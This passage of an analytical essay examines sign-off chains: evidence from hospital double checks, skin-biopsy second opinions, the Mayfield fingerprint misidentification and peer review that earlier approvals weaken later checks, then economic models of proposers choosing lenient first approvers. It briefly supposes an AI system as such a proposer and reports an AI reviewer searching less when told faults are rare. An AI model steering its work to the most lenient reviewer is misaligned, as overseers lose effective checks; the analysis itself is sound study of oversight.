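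Checkers also search less when they believe faults are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI model. The reviewer could look up the sources behind a draft, and nine lookups were enough to cover every line. In 40 pairs of trials, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. The drop in lookups accounted for all the additional misses, because the reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed.

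Searching less would have been sensible if the 3% figure had been true, so the failure came from the wrong figure, not carelessness. A human approver who assumes that earlier stages removed nearly all the faults could make the same mistake. The result comes from one AI model on one kind of task, and people adjust their effort less precisely.

### Counting on the next check

An early checker may also relax because others will check later. Norman asks whether anyone would take extra steps to check something that several people have already checked and several more will check afterwards. His example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman guesses that the problem went unnoticed partly because there were so many reviewers. They could also have relied on the same mistaken drawing,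 which would have misled them however carefully they checked.

Experiments have found little sign that first checkers search less when they expect a second check. In the study of copper parts, inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many cracks as those who worked alone. First checkers did not reduce their effort in either of Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiments, and the first inspectors in Cymek's 2024 experiment without visible marks searched for about as long as people on their own. An existing approval therefore seems to reduce effort more than the prospect of a later one, possibly because a first checker has seen no evidence that the next person is any good.

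These experiments lasted about an hour, whereas a team lead may work with the same security reviewer for years. If the reviewer regularly catches what the team lead misses, the team lead learns that mistakes at this stage do little harm, and a more careful reviewer reinforces this more strongly.

The two effects could then reinforce each other. Suppose the team lead counts on the security reviewer and catches 70 of every 100 faults instead of 90, and the reviewer trusts the team lead and catches only half of the remaining 30. Fifteen faults get through, compared with ten if the team lead had worked carefully and there had been no second check.

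## How seeing an earlier verdict changes the later one

An approver who sees that someone has already approved a change can read every line, take as long as usual, and still miss more problems than they would have otherwise. This can happen because most reviews leave room for interpretation. For example, odd login code could be a way in for an attacker or just clumsy programming, and a security reviewer may lean towards "clumsy" after seeing that the team lead approved it.

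Psychologists model such decisions with signal detection theory. In this model, the reviewer gives each change a suspicion score and rejects any change that scores above a threshold. Faulty changes tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer will approve some faulty changes and reject some sound ones wherever the threshold is set. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the reviewer's usual threshold produces the error rates used earlier, 10% misses and 5% false rejections. If the team lead's approval makes the reviewer raise the threshold by half a standard deviation, misses rise to about 22% and false rejections fall to about 1.6%, even though the reviewer reads the code just as closely.

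The reviewer is partly justified in raising the bar for flagging a fault, because faults are rarer among changes that the team lead has passed. In the earlier example, there was one faulty change for every nine sound ones before the first approval and one for every 85 or so after it. If the usual bar was right before the approval, it should now be about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher, and at that level the reviewer will miss about 30% of the remaining faults. The reviewer goes wrong by raising the bar more than the team lead's check justifies, or by misreading the code so that a faulty line looks sound. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can lead to either mistake.

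### Primed and independent checks

Much of the evidence comes from double checks of drugs in hospitals. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, gives the usual definitions in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. In an independent double check, two people separately check the same parts of a task, and neither knows the other's results. In a primed check, they work together, or one of them suggests what the other should find.

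Naming the drug is enough to prime the nurse who checks it. Even without that, seeing a syringe already filled to the 2 ml line may prime the nurse, because it suggests the intended dose. To check the dose independently, each nurse would have to work it out from the patient's chart before looking at what the other had drawn up. Even then, the check isn't completely blind, because the second nurse knows that a colleague has prepared the drug and presumably thinks it is right.

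### Double checks on hospital wards

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Trained observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how a dose had been checked then compared it with the patient's records.

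Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs and set out the steps in detail. The rule applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1.0%) independently and gave 3,296 (92.5%) a primed check. The other 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. A manager who counted second signatures would have wrongly concluded that nurses almost always followed the rule.

The table compares doses that had a full double check, which was nearly always primed, with doses that did not. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of an error were lower with the double check.

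| Double check | Errors per 100 doses with it | Errors per 100 doses without it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| Optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

The error rates are high because Westbrook and colleagues counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. Where a double-check was required, they found no significant link between doing it and errors or their potential severity. Where it was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and those doses had fewer and less serious errors than the rest.

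This was an observational study, so it can't show what caused the difference. Nurses decided when to do an optional check, and were more likely to do one when they weren't doing other tasks at the same time. A nurse who has time to find a colleague probably also has time to measure carefully. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but not for things that nobody recorded, such as whether a dose had looked strange. For the required checks, the bias could run the other way. If nurses mostly skipped the check on doses they were sure about, the unchecked doses would look safer than average and hide a real benefit. The confidence interval for required checks also includes both a cut of about a third in the odds of an error and a rise of about a fifth.

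The poor result of the required checks is hard to attribute to priming, because the optional checks were just as primed. Only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent. A nurse who asks for an optional check may do so because something about the dose worries her, and may tell her colleague what it is. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which fits this explanation. The study included only 43 independent checks, too few for Westbrook and colleagues to test whether independent checks work better than primed ones.

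Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing a day and cost around 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Nurses depart from the rule mostly for practical reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse all made nurses less likely to follow checking rules. They also note that many studies count a recorded second check as compliance, whether or not it was independent. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, 2024) spent 230 hours observing children's wards at three English hospitals. On one ward, a computer on a large trolley took up one person's space in the medicine room, so two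 nurses could barely work there together, let alone separately.

A second nurse can also check an incorrect step and miss the error. In the simulated emergencies observed for *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors made before the nurses' double check still reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the mistake. Haste may explain this just as well as priming, since emergencies leave little time to think and the study didn't compare these nurses with others who checked independently.

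### Whether a second checker helps at all

Before the Sydney study, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) had already found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers were better than one. It reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three of them reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones.

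ISMP replied that both of the good studies comparing double with single checks had favoured double checks. One was observational, and the other was a randomised simulation in which double-checking helped nurses notice a wrong vial and, less clearly, a wrong dose for the patient's weight. ISMP described the checks in both studies as independent, although Westbrook and colleagues noted that the observational study never defined double-checking. ISMP also pointed out that none of the seven studies with a comparison had found single checks to be better, but this is weak support because most of the seven were small or poorly designed.

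The two sides disagree less than this suggests. ISMP recommends only a small number of independent checks at the most dangerous points, such as before certain high-risk drugs, and says that only two of the studies tested selective checks of that kind. In its reply, ISMP also warns about the influence of experienced colleagues. In the simulation, some inexperienced nurses suspected an error, but a more experienced second nurse talked them out of acting on it.

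Other industries have even less evidence. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found just nine studies: two in aviation, three on chemical manufacturing and four psychology experiments on proofreading or visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. That conclusion is a little out of date, because pairs did do better than people working alone in Cymek's later image-inspection experiments.

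*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of checking directly. In the study, 198 participants worked in pairs for 32 minutes in a simulated rail control room, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Participants did better on simple matching tasks than on tasks that required more analysis. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

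The rail experiment gives the best support so far for keeping checkers apart, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier verdict. People who check together may influence each other's judgement, distract each other or each leave part of the work to the other, and any of these could have lowered their accuracy. Johanna Westbrook also co-wrote the Sydney study, Koyama's review and both of these papers, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be.

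### A second opinion on a skin biopsy

A better way to measure the effect of an earlier verdict is to have the same expert judge the same case with and without one. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, did this with 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue under a microscope. Each doctor classified 18 biopsies of moles and possible melanomas on a five-class scale, from benign to more advanced invasive melanoma.

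At least 12 months later, the participants examined the same slides again. This time, the researchers showed them another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for some of the cases, chosen at random. The diagnosis was real, but always either more or less severe than the one the participant had given the first time. For the remaining cases, the researchers told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available. These cases served as a control, because doctors often change their minds about a difficult slide even without seeing another opinion.

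Participants tended to move their diagnoses toward the earlier ones they saw, whether those were more or less severe. They were 1.52 times as likely to make their diagnosis more severe when they saw a more severe one as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34–1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to make it less severe when they saw a less severe one (1.19–1.59). If 20 in every 100 diagnoses would have become more severe when participants saw no earlier diagnosis, about 30 would when they saw a more severe one. The second figure is more relevant to approvers because an earlier approval, like a milder diagnosis, suggests that there is nothing to worry about.

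Some participants changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. The pattern was similar among those who had said earlier that they were "not at all influenced" by other doctors' diagnoses, so an organisation can't identify who is open to influence by asking. *Second opinions likely influenced by initial dermatopathology diagnosis*, an AJMC news report on the trial, lists the test setting and the participants' specialist training as possible reasons why some paid less attention to the earlier diagnosis. If so, the effect could be stronger in everyday work.

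The trial does not show whether second readers become less accurate overall. Participants saw only diagnoses that conflicted with their own first reading, whereas in practice many earlier diagnoses would agree with the second reader's. A doctor who shifts towards the diagnosis of a colleague who is usually right will give more correct answers, but a hospital that wanted a separate opinion no longer gets one. For this reason, the researchers recommended hiding the first opinion "if the goal is to obtain an independent diagnostic" judgement, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). Most participants would have preferred to see the first opinion.

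Hiding the first opinion removes only one source of shared error. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) had 187 pathologists read similar slides alone, then simulated second opinions by combining their diagnoses. If two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the study added a third reading and used the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed. Measured against the consensus of three experienced pathologists, single readings were wrong 47.9% of the time and combined readings 44.8%. The study deliberately included a high share of difficult cases.

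Combining the readings halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%. If most pathologists see a slide as milder than it is, the majority vote will be too mild even when none of them knows what the others decided. A sign-off chain would catch more of these cases than a majority vote, because a single pathologist who saw something worse could stop the process, but it would also produce more false alarms.

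### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, after bombs exploded on trains in Madrid, Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from a plastic bag connected with the attack. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, ran one of the prints through a database, which returned 20 possible matches. He decided that the print belonged to the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match, and their unit chief reviewed both results and agreed.

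All three were wrong. In April, the Spanish police reported that they did not agree with the match, but laboratory staff told the FBI's counterterrorism division that they were "absolutely confident" in it. The Spanish police later matched the print to another man, Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification. By then, Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI apologised to him and his family.

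A panel of seven outside fingerprint experts, assembled by the FBI, concluded that the second and third examinations were "tainted" because both examiners knew Green's conclusion. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which had more time and interviewed more people, was less sure. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of its 2006 report on the case, found insufficient evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey. He had declined to be interviewed, and FBI rules had not required him to write down his reasons. Other witnesses said he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. He also didn't depend on Green for work or promotion.

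The unit chief was more forthcoming, telling investigators that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review. However, he wasn't the formal verifier and had not done a complete examination, so his admission is better evidence of how managers review results than of how verifiers examine prints.

The Inspector General's office gave weight to a fourth mistake. Kenneth Moses, an independent expert appointed by a court, also matched the print to Mayfield. He had no reason to protect the FBI's examiners, so his mistake is good evidence that loyalty to colleagues was not needed to produce the error. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of the verdict itself, because Moses knew what the FBI had concluded. He later recalled that his "mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he found eight matching details. Nobody knows what an examiner unaware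 of the FBI's conclusion would have decided.

All four examiners may simply have been misled by a rare coincidence. As many as ten details in the print from the bag matched details on both men's fingers. A search of a huge database is designed to find the closest prints, including those most likely to confuse an examiner when the true source isn't in the database. Every examiner therefore saw the same misleading evidence, and blind verification would not have changed that.

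The investigators also found evidence that expectation had changed what the examiners saw. Green charted 15 details that the print from the bag supposedly shared with Mayfield's finger. Five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and the print from the bag alone gave little or no reason to mark them. None of the five was among the seven details Green had entered for the database search before he saw Mayfield's print. The Inspector General's office concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print to the blurred print from the bag. Here the suggestion came from Mayfield's print, not from a colleague. A verifier who receives both prints and a colleague's conclusion is exposed to both influences, and either could lead the verifier to see details that aren't there.

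The unit chief said he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Verifiers who agreed with everything would have produced this record, but good verifiers might have too, because if examiners were wrong once in 1,000 times, there would have been only a few errors to catch.

### When experts become more cautious

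Knowing an earlier verdict doesn't always make people more likely to agree with it. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six pairs of prints to compare. Fifteen received no further information. Twelve saw conclusions supposedly from a competent examiner, and sixteen saw conclusions supposedly from an internationally known expert, with an official report to make the story convincing.

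Langenburg and colleagues report that seeing someone else's conclusions made specialists more cautious. They gave fewer definite answers, and fewer wrong ones, than specialists who saw none. Medical students in a similar experiment tended to follow the suggestion, especially when it was wrong. The specialists who saw earlier conclusions made four errors, and the students made 46. The student group was larger, with 86 people, but the difference would still be large if the groups were the same size.

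Caution can also do harm, since an examiner who calls a true match inconclusive may leave a crime unsolved. But a reviewer who becomes stricter after seeing an approval is better at catching faults than one who relaxes.

Experts may not all react this way. *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006) describes research by the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues in which fingerprint examiners made inconsistent decisions when they received irrelevant and misleading information about a case. A 2020 article in *Science & Justice*, summarised by the website Forensic Resources, found bias when colleagues reviewed bullet and cartridge comparisons without blinding. Higher-status examiners strongly influenced the outcome of discussions, which might tempt a proposer to have such a person sign off first.

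Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which examiners wrongly decided that one gun had fired two cartridge cases. They focused on a few markings that lined up and overlooked a mismatch between rounded and square corners that should have ruled out a match immediately. Verification by colleagues who knew the conclusion made the problem worse, and an outside expert found the mistake.

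### People who already have a view

At many conferences, peer reviewers first write their reviews alone and then discuss them. Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the person who speaks first has too much influence. They randomly divided papers at a large machine-learning conference into two groups. For one group they asked the reviewer with the most favourable opinion to open the discussion, and for the other the reviewer with the least favourable. If reviewers followed whoever spoke first, papers with a favourable opener should have been accepted more often, but the experiment found no evidence that they were.

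Reviewers had scored each paper from 1 to 6 before they saw anyone else's review. Those who gave lower scores seem to have been more active in the discussions, which could make the debate more critical regardless of who began it. But this pattern was similar in both groups of papers, so it doesn't explain the lack of a difference between them.

The result does not contradict the trial with pathologists, because the two studies tested different things. Every peer reviewer could see the other reviews once the discussion began, and only the order of speaking varied, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a colleague's review changes a reviewer's mind. It suggests that people who have already written down an opinion don't give it up just because someone who disagrees speaks first.

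*Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* reports five experiments on people who adjust an entry one after another, as contributors to online projects do. Participants saw an earlier contributor's numerical judgement and could change it. The researchers varied what participants learned about that contributor. In the first three experiments, with 85, 186 and 302 participants, the contributor's expertise, gender and group membership had no significant effect on whether people changed the judgement or by how much. Expertise again made no difference in a fourth experiment with 538 participants. In the fifth, with 878, the effects were statistically significant but smaller than the minimum the researchers considered meaningful.

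This is encouraging for organisations that worry about the influence of reputation, and it agrees with the earlier study of copper parts, in which a colleague's supposed experience made no difference to how many cracks inspectors found. But everyone in these experiments saw an earlier judgement, and its value could have influenced them all equally, whoever they thought had made it. Participants also had little to lose by changing a stranger's number, whereas a junior nurse who corrects a senior one has to keep working with her.

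The results probably differ between settings partly because some people had a firm opinion of their own before they saw someone else's. The dermatopathologists had judged the same slides at least a year earlier, but few are likely to have remembered their decisions. The peer reviewers had their own recent written opinions in front of them. Some forensic laboratories apply this principle by releasing case information in stages, so that examiners record what they see before they learn more.

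The available answers may also matter. The dermatopathologists had to choose one of five classes, so anyone in doubt could easily move one class closer to a colleague's answer. Fingerprint specialists could call the evidence inconclusive, so they could avoid the suggested answer without directly contradicting a famous expert. They also knew that a false match can send an innocent person to prison, and the Mayfield case was only a few years old. A security reviewer who can only approve or reject has no such middle option, and will tend to approve when in doubt if the company treats rejection as an accusation against the team lead.

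An earlier verdict has less influence when the evidence is clear. Pathologists often disagree about difficult moles, so a colleague's opinion can easily sway them. But a reviewer who has just broken in through the login page will not dismiss the flaw because someone else approved the code. When code is ambiguous, the usual sign-off chain is closer to the pathology trial than to peer review, because the reviewer sees the team lead's approval before forming an opinion.

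## Seeking the easiest approval first

If an early approval makes later approvers search less for faults or judge more generously, a proposer can benefit from going to a lenient approver first and then showing that approval to the others. A lenient approver here is one who lets through a larger share of faulty proposals than the others do. The proposer could be a programmer, a drug company or an AI system, and may do this without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a programmer might always ask the colleague who replies fastest, who may reply quickly because they read less of the code.

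The strategy works if four things are true:

- The proposer can influence who approves first.
- Approvers differ in leniency.
- Later approvers see the verdict but not why the proposer went to that person first.
- Later approvers don't correct for this.

### A lenient approval mistaken for a strict one

Suppose half of all proposals are sound. A lenient approver passes 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones, while a strict approver passes 80% and 10%. The lenient approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 0.5 to

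0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61,

and the strict approval raises it to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89. A later approver inspects a proposal fully if this probability is below 0.85 and otherwise waves it through. They will therefore inspect after a lenient approval if they know that it was lenient, but not if they mistake it for a strict one.

The table shows the outcomes for 500 sound and 500 faulty proposals, assuming that the later approver, when inspecting, is as accurate as the strict approver and makes independent errors.

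| First approval | What the later approver does | Sound proposals approved | Faulty proposals approved | Faulty share of all approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, read correctly | Waves through | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| Lenient, read correctly | Inspects | 380 | 30 | 7% |
| Lenient, mistaken for strict | Waves through | 475 | 300 | 39% |

The mistake lets through ten times as many faulty proposals. The later approver thinks about one in nine of the proposals they approve is faulty, when almost two in five are.

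The lenient approver in this example is also worse at telling sound proposals from faulty ones, but leniency alone would cause the problem. In the signal detection model described earlier, an approver who could tell them apart as well as the strict approver, but whose threshold passed 95% of sound proposals, would pass about 32% of faulty ones. Their approval would raise the probability that the proposal is sound to 0.75, which is still too low to justify skipping the inspection.

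### How much choice proposers have

People often choose who will judge them. *Sequential Decisions with Tests* (Gill and Sgroi, 2005) gives the examples of job applicants choosing referees, film studios deciding whom to invite to early screenings, and companies about to sell shares choosing among auditors with different reputations. In software, Chromium's guidance is written for programmers who pick their own reviewers. Even where a company fixes the stages of approval, a programmer may be able to choose between two qualified security reviewers, or wait until the stricter one is away.

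Choosing the order of approvers can be enough to make a faulty proposal more likely to pass. Suppose a lenient and a strict approver must both sign. If the strict one goes first, a faulty proposal has at most a 10% chance of getting both signatures. If the lenient one goes first and the strict one then signs without checking, the chance is 60%. The form carries the same two signatures in either case. If each approver inspected every proposal fully, the order would make no difference.

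Some evidence suggests that approvers differ in leniency. The senior developers described earlier, who accepted each other's changes immediately, were presumably more lenient than a reviewer who reads the code. Many approvals in the code-review records also came without comments. But those records don't show that particular people are consistently lenient, which is what a proposer would need to know. Someone who submits proposals every week has a better chance of learning which approvers are lenient than someone who submits one a year.

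### Winning over one person to persuade another

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models this kind of persuasion. A sponsor needs every member of a committee to approve a project. Each member will either gain G or lose L from it but doesn't know which. Members can find out by studying a report, at a cost c, but only if the sponsor gives it to them. The sponsor wants as few members as possible to study it, because anyone who does may discover that they would lose from the project and refuse to approve it.

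A member who stands to gain G or lose L, and can't study the report, will approve if their chance of gaining is at least L / (G + L). If gains and losses are equal, this is 50%. Suppose the team lead would gain from 70% of projects like this one and the security reviewer from 40%, and that every project that benefits the reviewer also benefits the team lead. Without the report or the team lead's approval, the reviewer would refuse to sign. But if the team lead studies the report and approves, the reviewer's chance of gaining rises to 40/70, or about 57%, so the reviewer signs without reading it. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The project passes 70% of the time, compared with 40% if the sponsor had given the report to the reviewer instead.

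A friendlier team lead can be less useful to the sponsor. If the team lead would gain from 85% of projects, their approval raises the reviewer's chance of gaining to only 47%, so the reviewer has to study the report, and the project's chance of approval falls back to 40%. A "champion", who is so confident of gaining that they wouldn't bother to read the report, doesn't help, because the reviewer learns nothing from their approval. The sponsor should therefore approach the friendliest person whose approval will still convince the others. In this example, this is a team lead who gains from 80% of projects.

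The reviewer in the model correctly allows for the team lead being easier to please, but still signs off on a project without examining it, despite a 43% chance that it will harm the reviewer. A proposer can therefore gain from choosing who approves first, even when later approvers reason perfectly.

Adding an approver can make a project more likely to pass. Caillaud and Tirole consider approvers who are so pessimistic about a project that they wouldn't study the report if the decision were theirs alone. Such an approver might still sign after a more open-minded colleague had studied it and approved. Suppose half of the possible approvers are pessimists, and the other half would gain from 40% of projects. A single approver chosen at random accepts 20% of projects, but a pair accepts 30%. The pair's higher rate requires their interests to be aligned closely enough that the colleague's approval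 persuades the pessimist.

The sponsor can do better still by keeping approvers unsure about who has studied the report. Suppose two people would gain from the same 40% of projects. If one studies the report and the other relies on them, 40% of projects pass. Suppose instead that the sponsor gives the report to one of them, chosen at random, half the time, and to neither the other half. Anyone who doesn't receive the report can't tell whether the other person has it. When their signature matters, the chance that the project is good for them is exactly 50%, so they sign. Now 70% of projects pass, including every one that nobody studied. The scheme fails if the two approvers ask each other before voting whether they have seen the report.

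In Caillaud and Tirole's model, the sponsor decides who gets the report, whereas approvers in a software company can usually open the code themselves. If members could demand the report, they would want at least as much study of the project as the sponsor does, and sometimes more. The model therefore fits best where the later approver depends on the proposer for information, as when a director reads only a summary and a list of who has agreed.

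Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, adapted from an article by James Sebenius of Harvard Business School, recommends that negotiators use "backward mapping" to plan the order in which they approach people. The negotiator lists who influences whom and who tends to defer to whom, then starts planning from the person who will be hardest to persuade. They ask whose earlier agreement would most help persuade that person, then who could persuade those people, and so on back to the first conversation.

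The article calls "allies first" an unreliable rule. When the United States built a coalition against Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, Israel appeared to be its strongest ally in the region. But Israel's formal membership might have kept many Arab states out, so the US government started with other countries. Israel's support would have done harm because those states objected to it, not because it was too easily won. In a company, an early approval could do similar harm if it came from a colleague who signs everything and made the security reviewer suspicious.

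Muenster and Reisinger (2026) note that Sebenius described cases, from land purchases to political endorsements, in which negotiators had to choose whether to approach "harder" or "easier" people first. These cases show that experienced negotiators think about the order, but they don't show how often starting with the easier person works.

### The case for a tough test

Gill and Sgroi reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a proposer should seek a tough test because passing an easy one persuades hardly anyone. They start from the information cascade model, in which people decide in turn whether to endorse a proposer who is equally likely to be good or bad. Before anyone decides, the proposer takes a public test. The tester sees two pieces of evidence, each as reliable as the single piece everyone else has. The proposer passes if both pieces are favourable, fails if both are unfavourable,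 and passes with probability φ if they conflict. A test is tough if φ is below one half and easy if it is above. Everyone knows how tough the test is and whether the proposer passed.

The table gives the results when each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time.

| Test | Chance that a good proposer passes | Chance the proposer is good after a pass | Chance the proposer is good after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
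| Toughest (φ = 0) | 49% | 84% | 36% |
| Slightly tough (φ just below ½) | Just under 70% | Just over 70% | Just over 30% |
| Easiest (φ = 1) | 91% | 64% | 16% |

Passing any tough test can lift the probability above 70%, which outweighs any one person's contrary evidence, so everyone endorses the proposer. Failing a tough test leaves the probability above 30%, so people with favourable evidence of their own will still endorse, and the proposer can recover. Passing an easy test doesn't override anyone's evidence, and failing one is so damning that nobody endorses.

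A good proposer can therefore expect more endorsements from any tough test than from any easy one. The best choice is the easiest of the tough tests, since passing it is enough to persuade everyone. It brings at most 50% more endorsements than a neutral test, where φ is exactly one half. A bad proposer has to choose the same test, since any other choice would reveal that they are bad.

Gill and Sgroi compare this with Taylor's research on house sales. A seller may benefit from asking a high price because buyers can then blame a slow sale on the price and not the house.

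Their proposer wants as many endorsements as possible, but can survive some refusals. In a sign-off chain, one refusal ends the process, so it doesn't help that failing a tough test does less harm. Suppose the test is the first stage of the chain and evidence is again right 70% of the time. With the slightly tough test, a good proposer gets through the whole chain just under 70% of the time, because every later approver follows a pass. With the easiest test, the proposer passes 91% of the time, but the next approver still relies on their own evidence, so the overall chance is 64%. With the toughest test, it is 49%. The slightly tough test is still the best, but the easiest test is now better than the toughest.

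The advice can also change when the proposer is a firm that can adjust its price. Gill and Sgroi, in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, find that such a firm chooses either the toughest or the softest reviewer. The toughest is best when consumers start out sceptical and can't judge the product well themselves, and the softest is best when their own information is good enough. Being able to lower the price reduces the firm's loss if it fails an easy test. An approval chain has no obvious equivalent, unless the proposer can offer to scale the proposal down.

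### Friendly certifiers

The owner of a technology also chooses between easy and tough judges when seeking certification from an outside body, a practice economists call forum shopping. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describe a trade-off in which a tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but users are more likely to adopt it if that certifier endorses it.

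Users in the model judge a technology by its visible strengths, its hidden quality and any concessions from the owner, such as cheaper licences. The certifier discovers the hidden quality, but a friendly certifier also cares about the owner's profit, so it endorses some technologies that are slightly bad for users. Suppose a technology's visible features are worth −0.3 to users, and its hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1. Users will adopt an endorsed technology if they expect its total value to be at least zero. A certifier that endorses anything with a hidden quality above −0.4 says yes 70% of the time. The technologies it endorses have an average hidden quality of +0.3, just enough to offset the visible features. If the visible features were worth −0.1, the owner could use a friendlier certifier that says yes 90% of the time.

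Proposers whose technologies look stronger therefore go to friendlier certifiers, while those with weaker ones need a tougher certifier or bigger concessions. On this account, a proposer who goes to a lenient judge doesn't necessarily have something to hide. A programmer with an obviously harmless change might go to an easy reviewer because nobody will need the assurance of a stricter review.

Gill and Sgroi point out that, unlike in their own model, Lerner and Tirole's certifiers learn the technology's quality for certain and users have no evidence of their own. An endorsement from a certifier biased against the technology would therefore bring no extra benefit, because users have no unfavourable private evidence for it to outweigh.

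A seller can also influence what later buyers learn from earlier ones. Gill and Sgroi describe earlier work by Sgroi in which firms, whatever their product's quality, wanted a small group of customers to decide early. Chen and Papanastasiou's *Seeding the Herd* (2021) examines how manipulating this kind of social learning affects prices and welfare.

### Whether later approvers know who is lenient

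All three models of choosing an approver, test or certifier assume that later people know how friendly or tough the earlier judge was. If they do, the proposer does best with a judge who is just tough enough to persuade them. In the opening example, if the first approver passes 95% of sound proposals, the later approver starts inspecting once the first passes more than about 17% of faulty ones. Choosing an approver at that limit would raise a faulty proposal's chance of getting through from 10% with the strict approver to about 17%. Choosing the most lenient approver would backfire, because the later approver would inspect the proposal. A faulty proposal would then get through 6% of the time and a sound one 76%, compared with 10% and 80% with the strict approver.

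If the later approver assumes that every earlier approval came from a strict approver, every proposer does better by going to the lenient approver first. A faulty proposal then gets through 60% of the time and a sound one 95%. The better choice of first approver therefore depends mainly on whether later approvers know how lenient the first one was and allow for it.

Later approvers might also know that some colleagues are lenient without knowing which. Suppose a company has 20 possible first approvers, of whom one is lenient and the rest are strict. If the company assigned them at random, a proposal that passed the first approver would be sound with probability 0.87, and the later approver would be right to approve it without further checks. If the proposer always picks the lenient one, the probability falls to 0.61. A later approver who still assumes 0.87 is right about the average colleague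 but wrong to treat the one the proposer picked as average.

Even a few such proposers can make this error serious. If more than about 4% of proposals come from people who always pick the lenient approver, and the rest go to approvers at random, the average probability of soundness falls below 0.85. A later approver who can't tell the two groups apart should then inspect everything. Inspecting everything largely defeats the strategy, since a faulty proposal that went to the lenient approver now has only a 6% chance of passing. But it also penalises honest proposers, because a strict approval no longer spares them a second inspection unless they can prove that it was strict.

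Hidden refusals create a similar problem. Gill and Sgroi assume that everyone learns when a proposer fails the test, but a programmer in a company may be able to withdraw a rejected change and quietly ask somebody else. If approvers err independently, a faulty proposal has a 94% chance of getting at least one approval from three lenient approvers. Hidden refusals also make strict approvals less informative. With two attempts, a strict approver passes 96% of sound proposals and 19% of faulty ones, so an approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound to only about 0.83. A later approver who knows that every proposer gets a second try should inspect the proposal even after a strict approval.

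The inspection experiments described earlier suggest that people adjust to a colleague's performance when they can see it. But in a sign-off chain, a later approver mostly learns what a lenient colleague has missed by inspecting the proposals that colleague approved. An approver who doesn't inspect them learns of the faults only when they cause trouble, and by then may not connect them with the first approver.

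Approval rates are another clue to which approver is more lenient. In the example, the lenient approver passes 77.5% of proposals and the strict one 45%, a difference anyone with access to the records could see without inspecting the proposals. The comparison is fair only if both receive similar proposals. If programmers take their safest changes to one reviewer, that reviewer will have a high approval rate without being lenient.

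### Evidence from standards bodies

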